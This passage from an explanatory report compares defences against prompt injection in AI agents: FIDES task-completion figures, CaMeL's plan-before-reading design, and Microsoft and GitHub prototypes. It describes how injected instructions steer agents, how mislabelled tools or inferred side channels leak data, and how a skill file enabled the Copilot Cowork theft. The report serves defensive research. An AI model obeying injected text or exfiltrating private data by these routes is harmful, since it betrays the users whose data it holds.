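| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The simple average across the four settings is 84% for the unprotected agent, 42% for the ordinary agent with rules and 50% for FIDES. FIDES thus did better than the ordinary agent with rules, but security still lowered the average by about 34 percentage points. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", which describes their results with a stronger model better than it describes these.

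GPT-4o often mixed up the names of the stored texts or failed to use the separate model. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably fail fewer tasks because of such mistakes.

A better model can't recover the tasks that the rules are meant to block. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and an injection works by getting the agent to do the same. In over 40% of banking and Slack tasks, the right next step depended on what the agent had read, compared with 5% of office tasks. A company could therefore estimate how many tasks it would lose by counting how often its staff ask an agent to act on a document's contents.

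### CaMeL: a plan written before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes its plan earlier than FIDES does. Kolluri and colleagues class both systems as versions of Willison's Dual LLM pattern (2023), in which one model plans while another reads untrusted text. CaMeL's planning model writes a program from the user's request before any outside data arrives, and ordinary software then runs it and restricts where each value may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow (the order of the steps) from data flow (the values that pass between them).

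If the user asks the assistant to find Anna's contract and send it to the company's lawyer, the program might search the mailbox, pick out the contract and mail it to the lawyer's address from the user's contact list. An injection in one of the messages could make the reading model pick the wrong file, but it could not add a step or change the recipient. If the program instead took the lawyer's address from a message, the address would be untrusted, and a rule could block any email to it.

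One practical drawback of writing the program in advance is that the planning model has to know what each tool's output will look like before it sees any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, reports adding a full description of each tool's output to two benchmarks to get reasonable results. It describes this as modest work that a developer does once for each set of tools.

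A good description of the tools doesn't help with a request such as "do what Anna's email asks", because no planner can write the program for it without reading the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of designs that show the planner only trusted text. Rahman and Kim tested only the core of CaMeL, and they note that the complete system loses far more than the 10% in their test on tasks that depend on content.

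CaMeL also requires more computing. In a test with agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded 13,120 output tokens without CaMeL and 456,105 with it, about 35 times as many. Input tokens rose by 64%.

### Prototypes in 2026

Information-flow control reached developers in 2026, though only in experimental form. On 20 May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, it hides untrusted results from the main model. Developers can choose whether the toolkit blocks an action that breaks a rule or asks the user to approve it. The approval prompt shows the label that caused the problem.

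Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes another prototype, in GitHub's command-line programming agent. GitHub's connector labels text from public repositories as public and untrusted, and text from private ones as private and trusted. Once an agent has read both, it can't post to a public page by itself. This would stop the GitHub theft that Willison used to illustrate his three conditions. An agent that reads only public or only private repositories can finish its work without interruption.

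Reader labels can also prevent honest mistakes. In Microsoft's example, a user called Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to the figures yet, has asked about them. Alex is the only permitted reader of a reply based on both messages, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

Coverage is still narrow. The GitHub agent's built-in rules apply to selected tools from GitHub's own connector, and users have to turn the feature on. To add another connector to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe every tool's output, write code that assigns the labels, and write or choose a rule. Neither page reports how often the prototypes have blocked an attack or interrupted legitimate work.

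### What the labels miss

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that private data can't flow directly into anything an outsider can see. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider infers from the agent's choices, from timing or from the size of network messages. For example, if the agent looks up a public web page only after finding a dismissal letter, the request contains nothing private, but whoever runs the page learns that the letter exists. Closing these channels completely would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The ceiling of *k* × log₂(*N*) bits therefore still applies to an agent that follows every rule.

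The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right. Agent Framework treats any tool that a developer forgot to label as trusted and public, so a single omission can let a stranger's text through as if the user had written it. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse this default, which would be safer but cause more refusals. GitHub's labels mark everything in a private repository as trusted, presumably including a customer's bug report that an employee had copied there.

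Labels were less of a problem in the AgentDojo tests, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Developers of real systems don't have a list of the attacks they will face. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious payment. It decided based on the payment amounts, which were labelled as trusted even though anyone who can send the user money can choose an amount.

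Labels would not necessarily have prevented the Copilot Cowork theft either. The agent sent its message to the user, who was entitled to read every file involved, so the reader rule would have allowed it. The integrity rule would have stopped the message only if the software had labelled the skill file as untrusted, which it might not have done because the user had uploaded the file personally. Otherwise, to block the message, the developer would have had to know that Outlook and Teams load outside images and treat any message containing one as public.
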